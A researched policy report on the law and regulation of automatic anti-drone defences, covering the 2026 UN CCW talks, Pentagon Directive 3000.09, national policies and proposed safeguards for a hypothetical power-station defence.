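The law of armed conflict does not expressly require a person to approve each engagement, so it leaves more room for an automatic defence than the peacetime rules do. But it does require judgements about the target, the people nearby and the alternatives. If software fires by itself, people must make those judgements before they switch it on, and the judgements may be out of date by the time it fires. In September 2026 governments agreed a non-binding UN text on autonomous weapons, and in November they postponed the question of binding rules.

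### Three rules and three aircraft

The main rules on attacks come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, but most lawyers think its basic rules bind every state as customary law. Under the Protocol, violence in defence is also an attack, so a site's defenders must follow the rules when they shoot down a drone, even if the other side started the fight. Jamming that only sends a drone home is usually not an attack, but jamming that makes it crash into a crowded street may be.

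Distinction means attacking only military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

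Suppose an automatic cannon guards a power station in a country at war, and an enemy attack drone flies towards the transformers. The drone is plainly a military objective, so the harder question is how many civilians could die if it is shot down. If its warhead survives the fall and kills everyone within 20 metres, the lethal area is about 1,260 square metres. The expected number of deaths is about 0.13 on farmland with one person per 10,000 square metres, and about 250 in a market with one person per 5 square metres. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and lawyers disagree about whether protecting one's own civilians counts as a military advantage. Software can hold fire until the drone has passed the market, but a person must first decide how many deaths would be excessive.

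Next, a drone carrying blood to a hospital crosses the zone. It could be protected under the Protocol, which covers aircraft that a party to the conflict assigns exclusively to medical transport. Near the front, full protection depends on an agreement between the two sides, but even without one, soldiers must not attack a medical aircraft once they have recognised it. Because a red cross on a small airframe can't be seen from a kilometre away, the Protocol's annex also provides for a flashing blue light, radio signals and transponder codes. A commander whose software never recognises anything as medical is still bound by this duty, because verifying a target includes looking for such signals where feasible.

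An airliner carrying civilians is a civilian object. It could become a military objective, for example by also carrying troops, but even then the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare, allows an attack only if diverting the airliner is not feasible and the expected casualties are not disproportionate. Software cannot make those judgements, so it is sensible to set the defence never to engage an airliner, and to close the airspace or connect the defence to civil flight data.

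An operator who must confirm each target can reconsider these judgements every time, whereas a fully autonomous system relies on those made when somebody switched it on.

| Judged at switch-on | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|
| Which types of craft are hostile | An ally starts flying a similar drone |
| Who else is in the airspace | A hospital sends a drone, or an evacuation flight gets permission to cross |
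| How many people are under the likely wreckage | A factory shift ends and workers fill the road |
| Whether a gentler method would work | An interceptor with a net becomes available |
| Whether the fighting continues | A ceasefire begins |

The Protocol requires attackers to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. The duty would mean little if a commander could avoid it by not monitoring the attack, so the better reading is that the commander must arrange for a person or a sensor to notice if the target is not military.

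A short authorisation makes this much easier. If something relevant changes once every ten days on average, the chance that it changes is about 1 in 10,000 during a 90-second authorisation, 5 per cent during a 12-hour night and 95 per cent during a month. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Brazil similarly warned that if a munition searches for a target for hours or days, circumstances may have changed substantially by the time it strikes, even if a person chose the target.

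None of this makes automatic fire unlawful in itself. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but can't justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The example of the power station's cannon supports that view, because the same settings could be lawful over a closed stretch of sea and unlawful under an open air corridor.

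### Objects and people

Governments worry less about automatic weapons that attack objects than about those that attack people. Norway told the UN group that close-in weapon systems, such as the Phalanx gun, raise no particular concerns about human judgement and control. An uncrewed drone can't surrender or be wounded, and a missile is hard to mistake for anything civilian. The law forbids attacking soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so software that targets people would have to detect signs such as a dropped rifle or a collapse and interpret them correctly.

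The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) builds on this difference in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, which calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because an object's use can change. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians when the weapon strikes.

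The difference between objects and people is less clear when the object has a crew. Tanks and warships are military by nature, so the ICRC's rules would let an autonomous weapon attack them with people inside. Killing an enemy crew is generally lawful, but the crew can surrender, and software that can identify a tank or warship may not detect that its crew is surrendering. Patriot's software was also searching for missiles, not people, in the two engagements that killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

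Wreckage from a downed drone can kill civilians even if the drone carried no payload. The Holy See asked the UN group to ban any autonomous weapon whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life. The proportionality rule allows some such loss, so the ban would be much stricter. It could forbid an automatic turret in a city even where letting the drone through would kill more people.

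### Is a small commercial drone military by nature?

The ICRC's working paper does not mention drones, but its distinction gives fairly clear answers for most intruders.

| Intruder | Military by nature? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Geran attack drone | Yes | Its makers built it to carry a warhead into a target |
| Decoy built to resemble a Geran | Probably | It has no civilian purpose |
| Shop-bought quadcopter with a grenade attached | No | It is a civilian product in military use |
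| Small attack drone assembled from hobby parts | Probably | Somebody built it as a weapon, though it may look like a toy |
| Speedboat packed with explosives | No | It is a civilian boat in military use |
| Purpose-built uncrewed attack boat | Yes | It has no civilian purpose |

The quadcopter fails the test even while carrying the grenade. It is then a lawful target, but under the ICRC's rule a person would have to select it. An army could argue that permanent changes, such as a built-in bomb release, turn a commercial model into a military one. That may be right, but the defender's radar can't detect the bomb release.

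The ICRC's rule is practical because it requires software to recognise a type of craft, which software does better than judging intent. But it would permit automatic fire against a Geran, where the site may not need it because it can often detect the drone early enough for a person to decide. The rule would forbid automatic fire against quadcopters, even though a person may be too slow to respond to one. In the earlier example, a quadcopter detected at 1 kilometre left only 12 seconds. For quadcopters, the site would need better detection or a non-lethal response such as jamming.

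### The draft of December 2025

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked from a draft that its Dutch chair revised repeatedly.

The GGE on LAWS's December *Rolling text* (2025) defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as any functionally integrated set of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still applied if somebody had set the target parameters beforehand, or if users employed the system only to destroy objects. An automatic anti-drone gun therefore counted as "lethal" even if it had never hurt anyone. The draft left open whether to exclude certain types of system. Norway later explained that some governments did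 not want to cover existing, largely uncontroversial weapons such as close-in guns.

The draft prohibited the use of these systems where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. The right-hand column shows how a power station might apply them.

| Measure in the draft | Possible setting at the site |
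|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Gerans and missiles, but nothing large enough for a crew |
| Limit the duration | 90 seconds during a raid |
| Limit the area | The sector over fields, below 500 metres |
| Limit the number of engagements | Forty, after which a person approves each one |
| Make deactivation possible | A stop switch, a timer or both |

A fixed site can meet these conditions more easily than a drone that roams over a front line, because the site's perimeter and surroundings are known. But the draft set no maximum for any of them and said only that states "should" adopt them. A government could set the duration to a year and claim to have limited it. An attacker could also use up the limit on engagements by sending forty decoys, and the operator would then have to confirm the armed drones one at a time.

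The draft accepted self-deactivation as an alternative to having a person who can switch the system off. A timer could therefore satisfy this measure with nobody present, though it would not respond to a ceasefire.

### What changed in September 2026

At the group's last session, which began on 31 August, several states tried to narrow the definition. The United States wanted to add "with lethal force", and Russia wanted to cover only systems that cause a person's death. China proposed limiting it to weapons designed to kill people. Norway objected that under a test based on deaths, nobody could tell whether a weapon was covered until it had fired. South Africa suggested covering only systems that can "positively" identify a target. Norway replied that a system that cannot do so is more worrying.

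The group adopted its report on 4 September. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the lawyer Aurel Sari, the definition now covers weapons and components that can together identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". The added phrase about loss of life seems to exclude defences that only destroy drones. But a United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the adoption, the chair said the test was what a system is capable of doing, not its purpose or primary function. On that reading, the definition covers a cannon that could kill a pilot, even if its owner points it only at drones. It is less clear whether it covers a net interceptor whose falling target might kill a passer-by.

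The definition also excludes systems when the people responsible for an attack have chosen the specific target or "specific group of targets". Pakistan had warned that this exception could leave the definition covering very little if a group could mean everything with certain characteristics. The chair recorded that the phrase means a grouping identified by people, such as a particular formation, and not a class from which the system picks. This distinction matters a good deal for the approval of whole raids, which the earlier calculation supported.

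| How the site uses its cannon | Covered, on the chair's reading? |
|---|---|
| An operator approves each drone | No |
| An officer approves thirty drones already on the screen | No, because they are a specific group |
| An officer approves anything from the east for the next 90 seconds | Yes, because the software picks from a class |
| The software picks targets while an operator watches | Probably, unless the operator intervenes |
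| The software picks targets and nobody watches | Yes |

Sari also notes that the adopted text describes components as "operating together" instead of "functionally integrated". The chair considered the meaning the same, but Sari thinks the new words may cover equipment that is merely able to contribute to targeting. For example, a power station's defence might use data from a civil airport's radar. If that made the radar part of a weapon system, the radar might need the legal review that the Protocol requires for new weapons.

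The group also dropped a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. The restriction to objects that are military by nature had disappeared by August, and the chair's later summary of the adopted text includes neither that restriction nor a ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

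### Constant control, or control in advance

Turkey joined the consensus and stated that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the text does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand.

This reading fits the December draft. None of the draft's measures requires a person to approve each target, and people set most of them, such as limits on area and duration, in advance. Turkey's position is weaker if it means that advance limits are always enough, because "context-appropriate" control could still require somebody to watch a cannon beside a busy road, though not one on an empty island.

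Russia argued in September that existing law fully covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It sees no convincing case for new prohibitions. The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, Jurist reports. Ukraine, which would have to follow any new rules during a war, called the draft a solid basis but asked other governments to consider the realities of combat.

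Many more states want to move towards binding rules. In September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the Review Conference of November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

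The consensus rule let a few states prevent that. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules. The experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

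Binding rules could still exist by 2035. A new protocol to the Convention takes effect six months after 20 states accept it. The most recent one, on explosive remnants of war, was adopted in 2003 and took effect three years later. On that timetable, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect around the end of 2031. But it would bind only the states that accepted it, and Russia and the United States have given little sign that they would accept it.

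### Who answers for a false engagement in war

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. In July 2025, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the shooting down of Flight MH17. The rule applies even when forces exceed their orders. If a unit switches on an automatic cannon, the cannon's fire counts as the unit's conduct, and the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

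State responsibility does not guarantee compensation for every mistake, because under humanitarian law the claimant must show that the state broke a rule. If a commander took every feasible precaution and the software still hit a medical drone, the state may not have broken any rule, though lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake excuses a state.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Command responsibility makes commanders liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not try to stop or punish them. Software is not a subordinate in this sense and can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person committed one, perhaps through the settings they chose. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness is not enough.

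A small risk repeated every night makes this harder. In the earlier wartime example, the software processed 16,000 friendly tracks a month and wrongly engaged 1 per cent of them. If one in 1,000 of those tracks is a medical helicopter, the software would hit one about every six months. The chance on a single night is about 1 in 190, so an officer who switches the system on can reasonably expect it not to hit one. Over a year, the chance of at least one hit is 85 per cent. The general who approves the system for the year therefore bears more responsibility than the officer on duty, although neither intends to hit a helicopter.

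The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap. The programmer can't foresee everything the machine will do, the commander doesn't control its choices, and nobody can punish a machine. He concluded that using the weapon is wrong if no person can fairly be blamed for a death it causes. Human Rights Watch has also warned of gaps in accountability.

The usual reply is that people remain responsible for deciding to use the weapon. Britain told the UN group that the human, not the system, exercises judgement and legal agency. The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and called for investigations, training and a responsible chain of command. It would also have prevented a system from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention, which answers part of Sparrow's worry about unpredictability.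 If a cannon follows fixed rules, a court can ask whether the commander tested it, knew its error rate and chose reasonable limits.

Courts have also convicted people who did not fire the weapon. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in bringing down MH17, although nobody had publicly identified the crew that launched the missile. The crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but that made no difference because the three men had no legal right to take part in the fighting. Members of a regular army, who have that right, would have had a stronger defence.

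The reply works well for reckless commanders but less well for a death that follows from several small faults, such as a gap in the training data, a rushed test and an outdated list of flights. In that case, perhaps no individual deserves a conviction. Mistakes by human crews can also leave nobody to convict, but automation removes the person whose decision a court could examine most directly. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if nobody committed a crime. That would compensate the victims and give governments a financial reason to keep the error rate low, though it would not punish anyone.

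## Approval rules and safeguards for engagement without confirmation

While the treaty talks continue, national rules govern whether a weapon may fire without confirmation. The most detailed public one is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It already lets an automatic cannon defend a staffed military base without special review while an operator watches. The cannon may also fire with nobody watching if three senior officials approve it first. The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum time for an operator to step in, so much of the protection against false engagements has to come from how each site sets up its defence.

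### Which weapons need senior approval

The current version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both lethal and non-lethal force, so it applies to jammers as well as cannon. It binds the department and the armed forces, but not the police or power companies.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. Weapons under human supervision therefore count as autonomous too. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of aircraft counts as such a group, but a model of aircraft does not. The UN text makes the same distinction.

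| How a military site uses its weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each drone | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An officer approves thirty drones already on the screen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A cannon engages attacking drones while an operator watches | Operator-supervised | No, if people work at the site |
| The same cannon guards an unstaffed radio mast | Operator-supervised | Yes |
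| A jammer runs with nobody watching | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |
| A cannon fires with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes |

The most important exemption for site defence covers supervised weapons that engage equipment, not people, to protect a staffed installation from a "time-critical or saturation" attack. The weapon may be located elsewhere and defend the site through a network. A similar exemption covers the defence of ships and vehicles, including uncrewed ones. Officials must record why a weapon qualifies before development and again before its first operational use.

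This exemption applies in the situations that are hardest to supervise. The operator must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive does not specify whether stopping later shots is enough when the first is fired too quickly for the operator to prevent.

If a weapon needs a review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. A second approval is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that engineers can correct its software quickly. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an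 urgent military need.

Exempt weapons must still go through realistic trials against opponents who adapt, and engineers must test them again after software changes. The trials should give "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare. Under the directive, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not avoiding all risk by never firing. If a site can tolerate only 1 mistake in 100,000 harmless tracks, its operators would have to write that figure into the site's own requirements.

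An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Russia has altered its drones several times in a year, so an unsupervised cannon might need repeated reviews, and officials would be tempted to decide that few changes were substantial.

Almost nothing is public about how well the reviews work. Before the 2023 revision, no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still keeping quiet about any reviews nine months after the revision. The Pentagon must now report to Congress each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis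 of the annual defence acts.

### The human in the loop that the directive does not require

Horowitz (2025), who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that its supposed requirement for a human in the loop is a myth. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons either. Many people nevertheless believe that the directive requires a human in the loop, and in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

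The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, this means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A commander who studied the airspace and then switched on a cannon for the night could therefore meet the standard in principle.

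The phrase is unchanged from the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Other wording did change.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of a supervised site defence | Anything except humans | Equipment only |
| Position of the weapon | No mention of networks | May be away from the site |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Not exempt from review | Exempt if an operator supervises |
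| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets | No such sentence |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | No stated exception |

The last two changes matter less than they seem to. A weapon that picked new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous under the 2023 definition, and would need a review unless another exemption applied. The waiver does not cover the armed services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flow chart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits.

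Neither version clearly forbids a supervised weapon from firing at an aircraft with a pilot inside, because the aircraft itself is equipment. A site has to add that ban to its own rules.

### The update that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but does not say whether the exemptions should change. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it could have issued one without announcing it. It is therefore unknown whether the rules for site defence will change.

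The administration mainly objects to delay. In the order, it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy". In a strategy memo that January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

Critics who want tighter rules object to the speed as well as the content. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an accident, because the US could then lose access to foreign bases. An automatic battery on an ally's soil would be an obvious target for such manipulation. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the 2023 revision an inadequate response to the risks. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails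 on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress calls for protections in the defence act for 2027.

Both houses of Congress had drafted such provisions by July. The House version would require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The Senate version is more detailed, and according to NOTUS it would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to pass a law protecting human decisions about the use of force.

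CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a clearer definition of a weapon system, one that includes the whole chain of targeting software, because much of the decision now happens there. The program that labels a site's tracks would then fall under the same rules as the gun. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises the case of an approved group of tanks that scatters before the weapons arrive. Similarly, an officer defending a power station might approve firing on thirty drones, six of which then pass behind a hill. The software may detect eight objects coming out, two of them friendly interceptors. A sensible rule would make the approval lapse for any track that the sensors lose.

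The Pentagon is speeding up approval of counter-drone equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Hegseth told officials to treat delays as operational risks. The counter-drone task force will also keep hazard assessments for bases to share. Sharing saves time where the hazard is the same everywhere, such as how far a stray shell flies, but each base still has to find out who lives under its line of fire.

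Under a second memo, dated 5 November, officials must record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. An official who refuses a request therefore has to explain the danger of refusing. The paperwork favours approval unless an official who approves a request also has to record the danger of a false engagement. The earlier formula for when to fire depends on both the loss from inaction and the loss from a false engagement.

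Under an agreement that five US departments announced in November, the FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Sign Counter-Drone Agreement Led by White House Task Force* (2026).

Suppliers can impose limits too. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A site that used a model on such terms to classify drones might have to replace it before removing the operator. The June order directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would also protect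 a site from an unannounced update that invalidated months of testing.

### Britain and France

British policy, set out by the defence ministry in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can take the form of real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so an unsupervised cannon could be acceptable if its limits were tight enough. Unlike the American directive, the policy does not list exemptions for particular kinds of defence.

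France rejects "fully autonomous" lethal weapons but defines them narrowly. In 2021, its Defence Ethics Committee described them as weapons that can change their own rules of operation and act without any human assessment of the situation. The committee accepted "partially autonomous" weapons if a commander sets the rules and remains responsible. A cannon with fixed rules would probably count as partially autonomous, even though the Pentagon would call it autonomous.

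A French minister could thus truthfully reject full autonomy while approving a cannon that would need senior review in an American programme. It is more useful to compare what each government would allow between the moment a commander switches on the cannon and the moment it fires, because comparing the policies by their labels is misleading.

### Ten safeguards at the site

Each safeguard in the table addresses a failure that has already happened or is likely according to earlier calculations. Few of the safeguards have been tested individually, so most of the evidence comes from incidents.

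| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published boundary and closed airspace | Missiles hit an airliner near Grozny during a drone raid | None when firing, but traffic must clear first | The Army's border lasers shot down eleven drones under FAA coordination |
| List of permitted flights | Soldiers shot down a US border agency's drone | Under a second | No measured result |
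| Limits on targets | A Tornado fitted Patriot's criteria for a missile | None | Few known deaths from ships' automatic guns, which use speed limits |
| Limits on hours and engagements | A Patriot officer lost track of the automatic mode | None until a limit is reached | No direct test |
| Escalation from warning to force | Most intruders are hobbyists | Perhaps 20 seconds a step | World Cup agencies dealt with over 300 drones without force |
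| Safe state after a fault | A misaligned launcher in Tehran fired at an airliner | No defence, or a slower one, during the fault | None from long unattended trials |
| Stop control | A gun keeps firing after a mistake | None | Weak, because people took over slowly in experiments |
| Tamper-proof logs | Officials disagreed about what a laser hit in Texas | None | Recorded data showed that the *Vincennes* crew had misread the airliner's height |
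| Trials without live effectors | Nobody knows the error rate | Months before service, none afterwards | Tests exposed Patriot's misclassifications, but the Army deployed it anyway |
| Independent incident review | Early explanations are often wrong | None, unless the site suspends automatic fire | Inquiries corrected first reports from the *Yuugiri* and Lohatla |

The size of the closed airspace determines how much warning a lost pilot gets. If a cannon reaches 1.5 km, a light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second takes 170 seconds to come within range from a boundary 10 km away, which gives controllers time to call the pilot several times. If the boundary is 3 km away, they have only 30 seconds.

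A list of permitted flights should give the time, route and height of each flight, because a drone can copy another's identity. Staff may also leave flights off the list. If a site expects 200 permitted flights a month and staff leave out 1 per cent, two will be missing. Absence from the list can therefore be a reason to look more closely, but not a sufficient reason to fire.

Limits on the number of engagements reduce the harm from a repeated mistake. If the software mistakes thirty geese for drones, a limit of five stops it after the fifth engagement. Once the cannon reaches the limit, it should go back to requiring human confirmation rather than switch off.

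The escalation rule must specify what happens when time runs out. If the site in the earlier example detects a drone at 3 km, flying at 20 metres per second, it has 127 seconds until the last useful launch of an interceptor. Identification takes 15 seconds, trying to reach the pilot takes 30 and attempting a takeover takes 20, which leaves 62 seconds for a person to decide whether to launch. If the drone appears at 1 km, there is no time to try to reach the pilot or take over the drone. A peacetime site should then close or move its staff to shelter, unless a person has good evidence of an attack, because running out of time to warn the pilot doesn't make the drone hostile.

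A system must detect that it has failed before it can enter a safe state. One cheap check is a metal reflector on a mast. The radar should detect it at the same bearing and distance every time, and automatic fire stops if it doesn't. This would catch the kind of misalignment that contributed to the Tehran shootdown. Suppose a sensor develops a fault every 112 hours on average, which even a faultless two-week trial cannot rule out. With an inspection every 12 hours, a fault goes undetected for an average of six hours, and the site runs on bad data about 5 per cent of the time. With an automatic check every minute, that share falls below 0.01 per cent for faults that the check can detect.

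A lost link to headquarters is harder to handle. An attacker could use a jammer to shut down a defence that stops whenever the link fails, but if the defence keeps operating indefinitely, headquarters cannot order it to stop for a ceasefire. As a compromise, the cannon can keep operating until its current authorisation expires, perhaps after 90 seconds, and then return control to the crew on site.

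A stop control mainly limits how many mistakes follow the first. If a cannon engages a new target every 5 seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to recognise an error, the cannon engages four more targets before it stops. The control should cut the firing circuit directly, so that it works even if the software has frozen.

The log should contain the data that an investigation into a death would need and the names of the people who authorised fire. Engineers can make the log hard to falsify by adding to every record a short code calculated from that record's contents and the previous record's code. Altering a record then changes every later code. If the site sends the latest code to an outside body once a minute, it can't rewrite the log's history without that body noticing. The codes do not show whether the sensor data were correct when recorded.

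Aviation is a good model for the review, because accident investigators work separately from prosecutors and try to find causes. Investigators could suspend automatic fire in peacetime until they have a preliminary explanation. In wartime, a suspension would reward an enemy who tricked the defence into a false engagement, as Gallego feared. It would be better to suspend only the rule that failed, such as automatic fire at one type of target, and leave the rest of the defence running.

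### A power station in peace and in war

In a hypothetical example, an army unit guards a large power station with fields to the east and a town to the west. The unit has a radar, cameras, takeover equipment, net interceptors and a cannon. National law lets it use them under the conditions below.

| Setting | Peacetime | Wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | Small published no-fly zone | Closed within 10 km, except to listed flights |
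| What software does alone | Detects, tracks, points cameras, raises the alarm | Also fires the cannon at jet-powered attack drones |
| What a person must approve | Takeovers and net interceptors | Force against everything else |
| Cannon | Locked and disconnected | Connected, with its arc limited to the fields |
| Automatic engagements | None | Ten, after which a person approves each one |
| Duration | The normal state | At most 12 hours before renewal |
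| After a failed sensor check | Alarm only | Automatic fire stops and the crew takes over |

In wartime, automatic fire is limited to jet-powered drones because slower drones leave enough time for a person to approve the shot. Suppose the radar detects both types at 4 km, identification takes 15 seconds and an operator needs 10 more to approve. The cannon can fire while a drone is between 1.5 km and 300 metres away.

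| | Propeller drone, 50 m/s | Jet drone, 150 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance when identified | 3,250 m | 1,750 m |
| Distance when the operator approves | 2,750 m | 250 m |
| Firing time with approval | 24 s | None |
| Firing time without approval | 24 s | 8 s |

Asking the operator about a propeller drone costs nothing, because approval comes 25 seconds before the drone is in range. For a jet, the operator uses up all the time the cannon has. Better sensors would change this. If the radar detected jets at 5.25 km, an operator could approve each one just as it came within range. A site with money to spend should therefore consider a second radar, placed farther out, before it gives the decision to software. (Several jets at once would still overwhelm one operator, unless an officer could approve the whole formation.)

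The rule for automatic fire can be narrow. The jets fly at about 140 to 170 metres per second, according to Ukraine's figures, so the software might engage only tracks between 130 and 180. This excludes helicopters, airliners about to land and even Yartura's fast interceptor, which flies at about 125. The camera and laser rangefinder must also measure a wingspan of less than 6 metres, which rules out fighters and nearly all other crewed aircraft. If cloud hides the drone from the camera, the cannon does not fire automatically. The site loses some protection on cloudy nights, but the system is much less likely to kill a pilot.

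Two people, relying on different evidence, should have to approve the switch to the wartime setting. An officer at the regional air-defence headquarters confirms that an attack is under way or likely. The unit's commander at the power station confirms that the airspace is closed, the list of flights is loaded and the road below the firing arc is empty. The commander then turns a physical key, so that a hacker in the network cannot connect the cannon. Neither the power company nor the software can switch the setting.

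The second approval adds little if both officers rely on the same false raid warning. The local checks therefore help only if the commander makes them instead of assuming that headquarters has.

Ending automatic fire should be easier than starting it. Either officer or air traffic control can end it alone, and it also ends when the timer runs out. The cannon then goes back to requiring human confirmation, so a panicked employee or a false call does not leave the power station defenceless. The commander locks the cannon again once headquarters confirms that the threat has passed.

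While automatic fire is on, an operator still watches the cannon. This supervision would probably keep it exempt from senior review under the American directive. Removing the operator would not make the cannon fire sooner, because in this mode it already fires without approval. The site would save the wages of the five people needed to staff a console around the clock and would not have to keep them near a target, but it would lose the only person who might stop the cannon after its first mistake.

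## Forecasts, programme dates and war games

NATO and the European Union both want large drone defences working along their eastern borders by the end of 2027. Neither has said that software will choose and destroy targets there without a person's approval. Their dates are therefore useful evidence about sensors and networks, but weak evidence that anybody will remove the operator by 2035. No published forecast appears to address directly whether that will happen, and the closest war games concern other weapons.

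### NATO's uncrewed zone

General Christopher Donahue, who commands the US Army in Europe and Africa, announced the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line in July 2025 (Defense News, 2025). It is now called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. The plan would put sensors and drones along 3,500 kilometres of border with Russia and Belarus, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*.

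In *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the concept's development, described a mainly uncrewed zone with three layers. Sensors and drones in the first layer watch for Russian movements, attack drones in the second disrupt the forces detected, and artillery and longer-range drones in the third destroy what remains. The zone is meant to weaken an invading army before NATO's soldiers have to fight it. This task differs from guarding a power station and needs weapons with a much longer range. The part closest to site defence is the network that would let one country detect a drone and another shoot it down.

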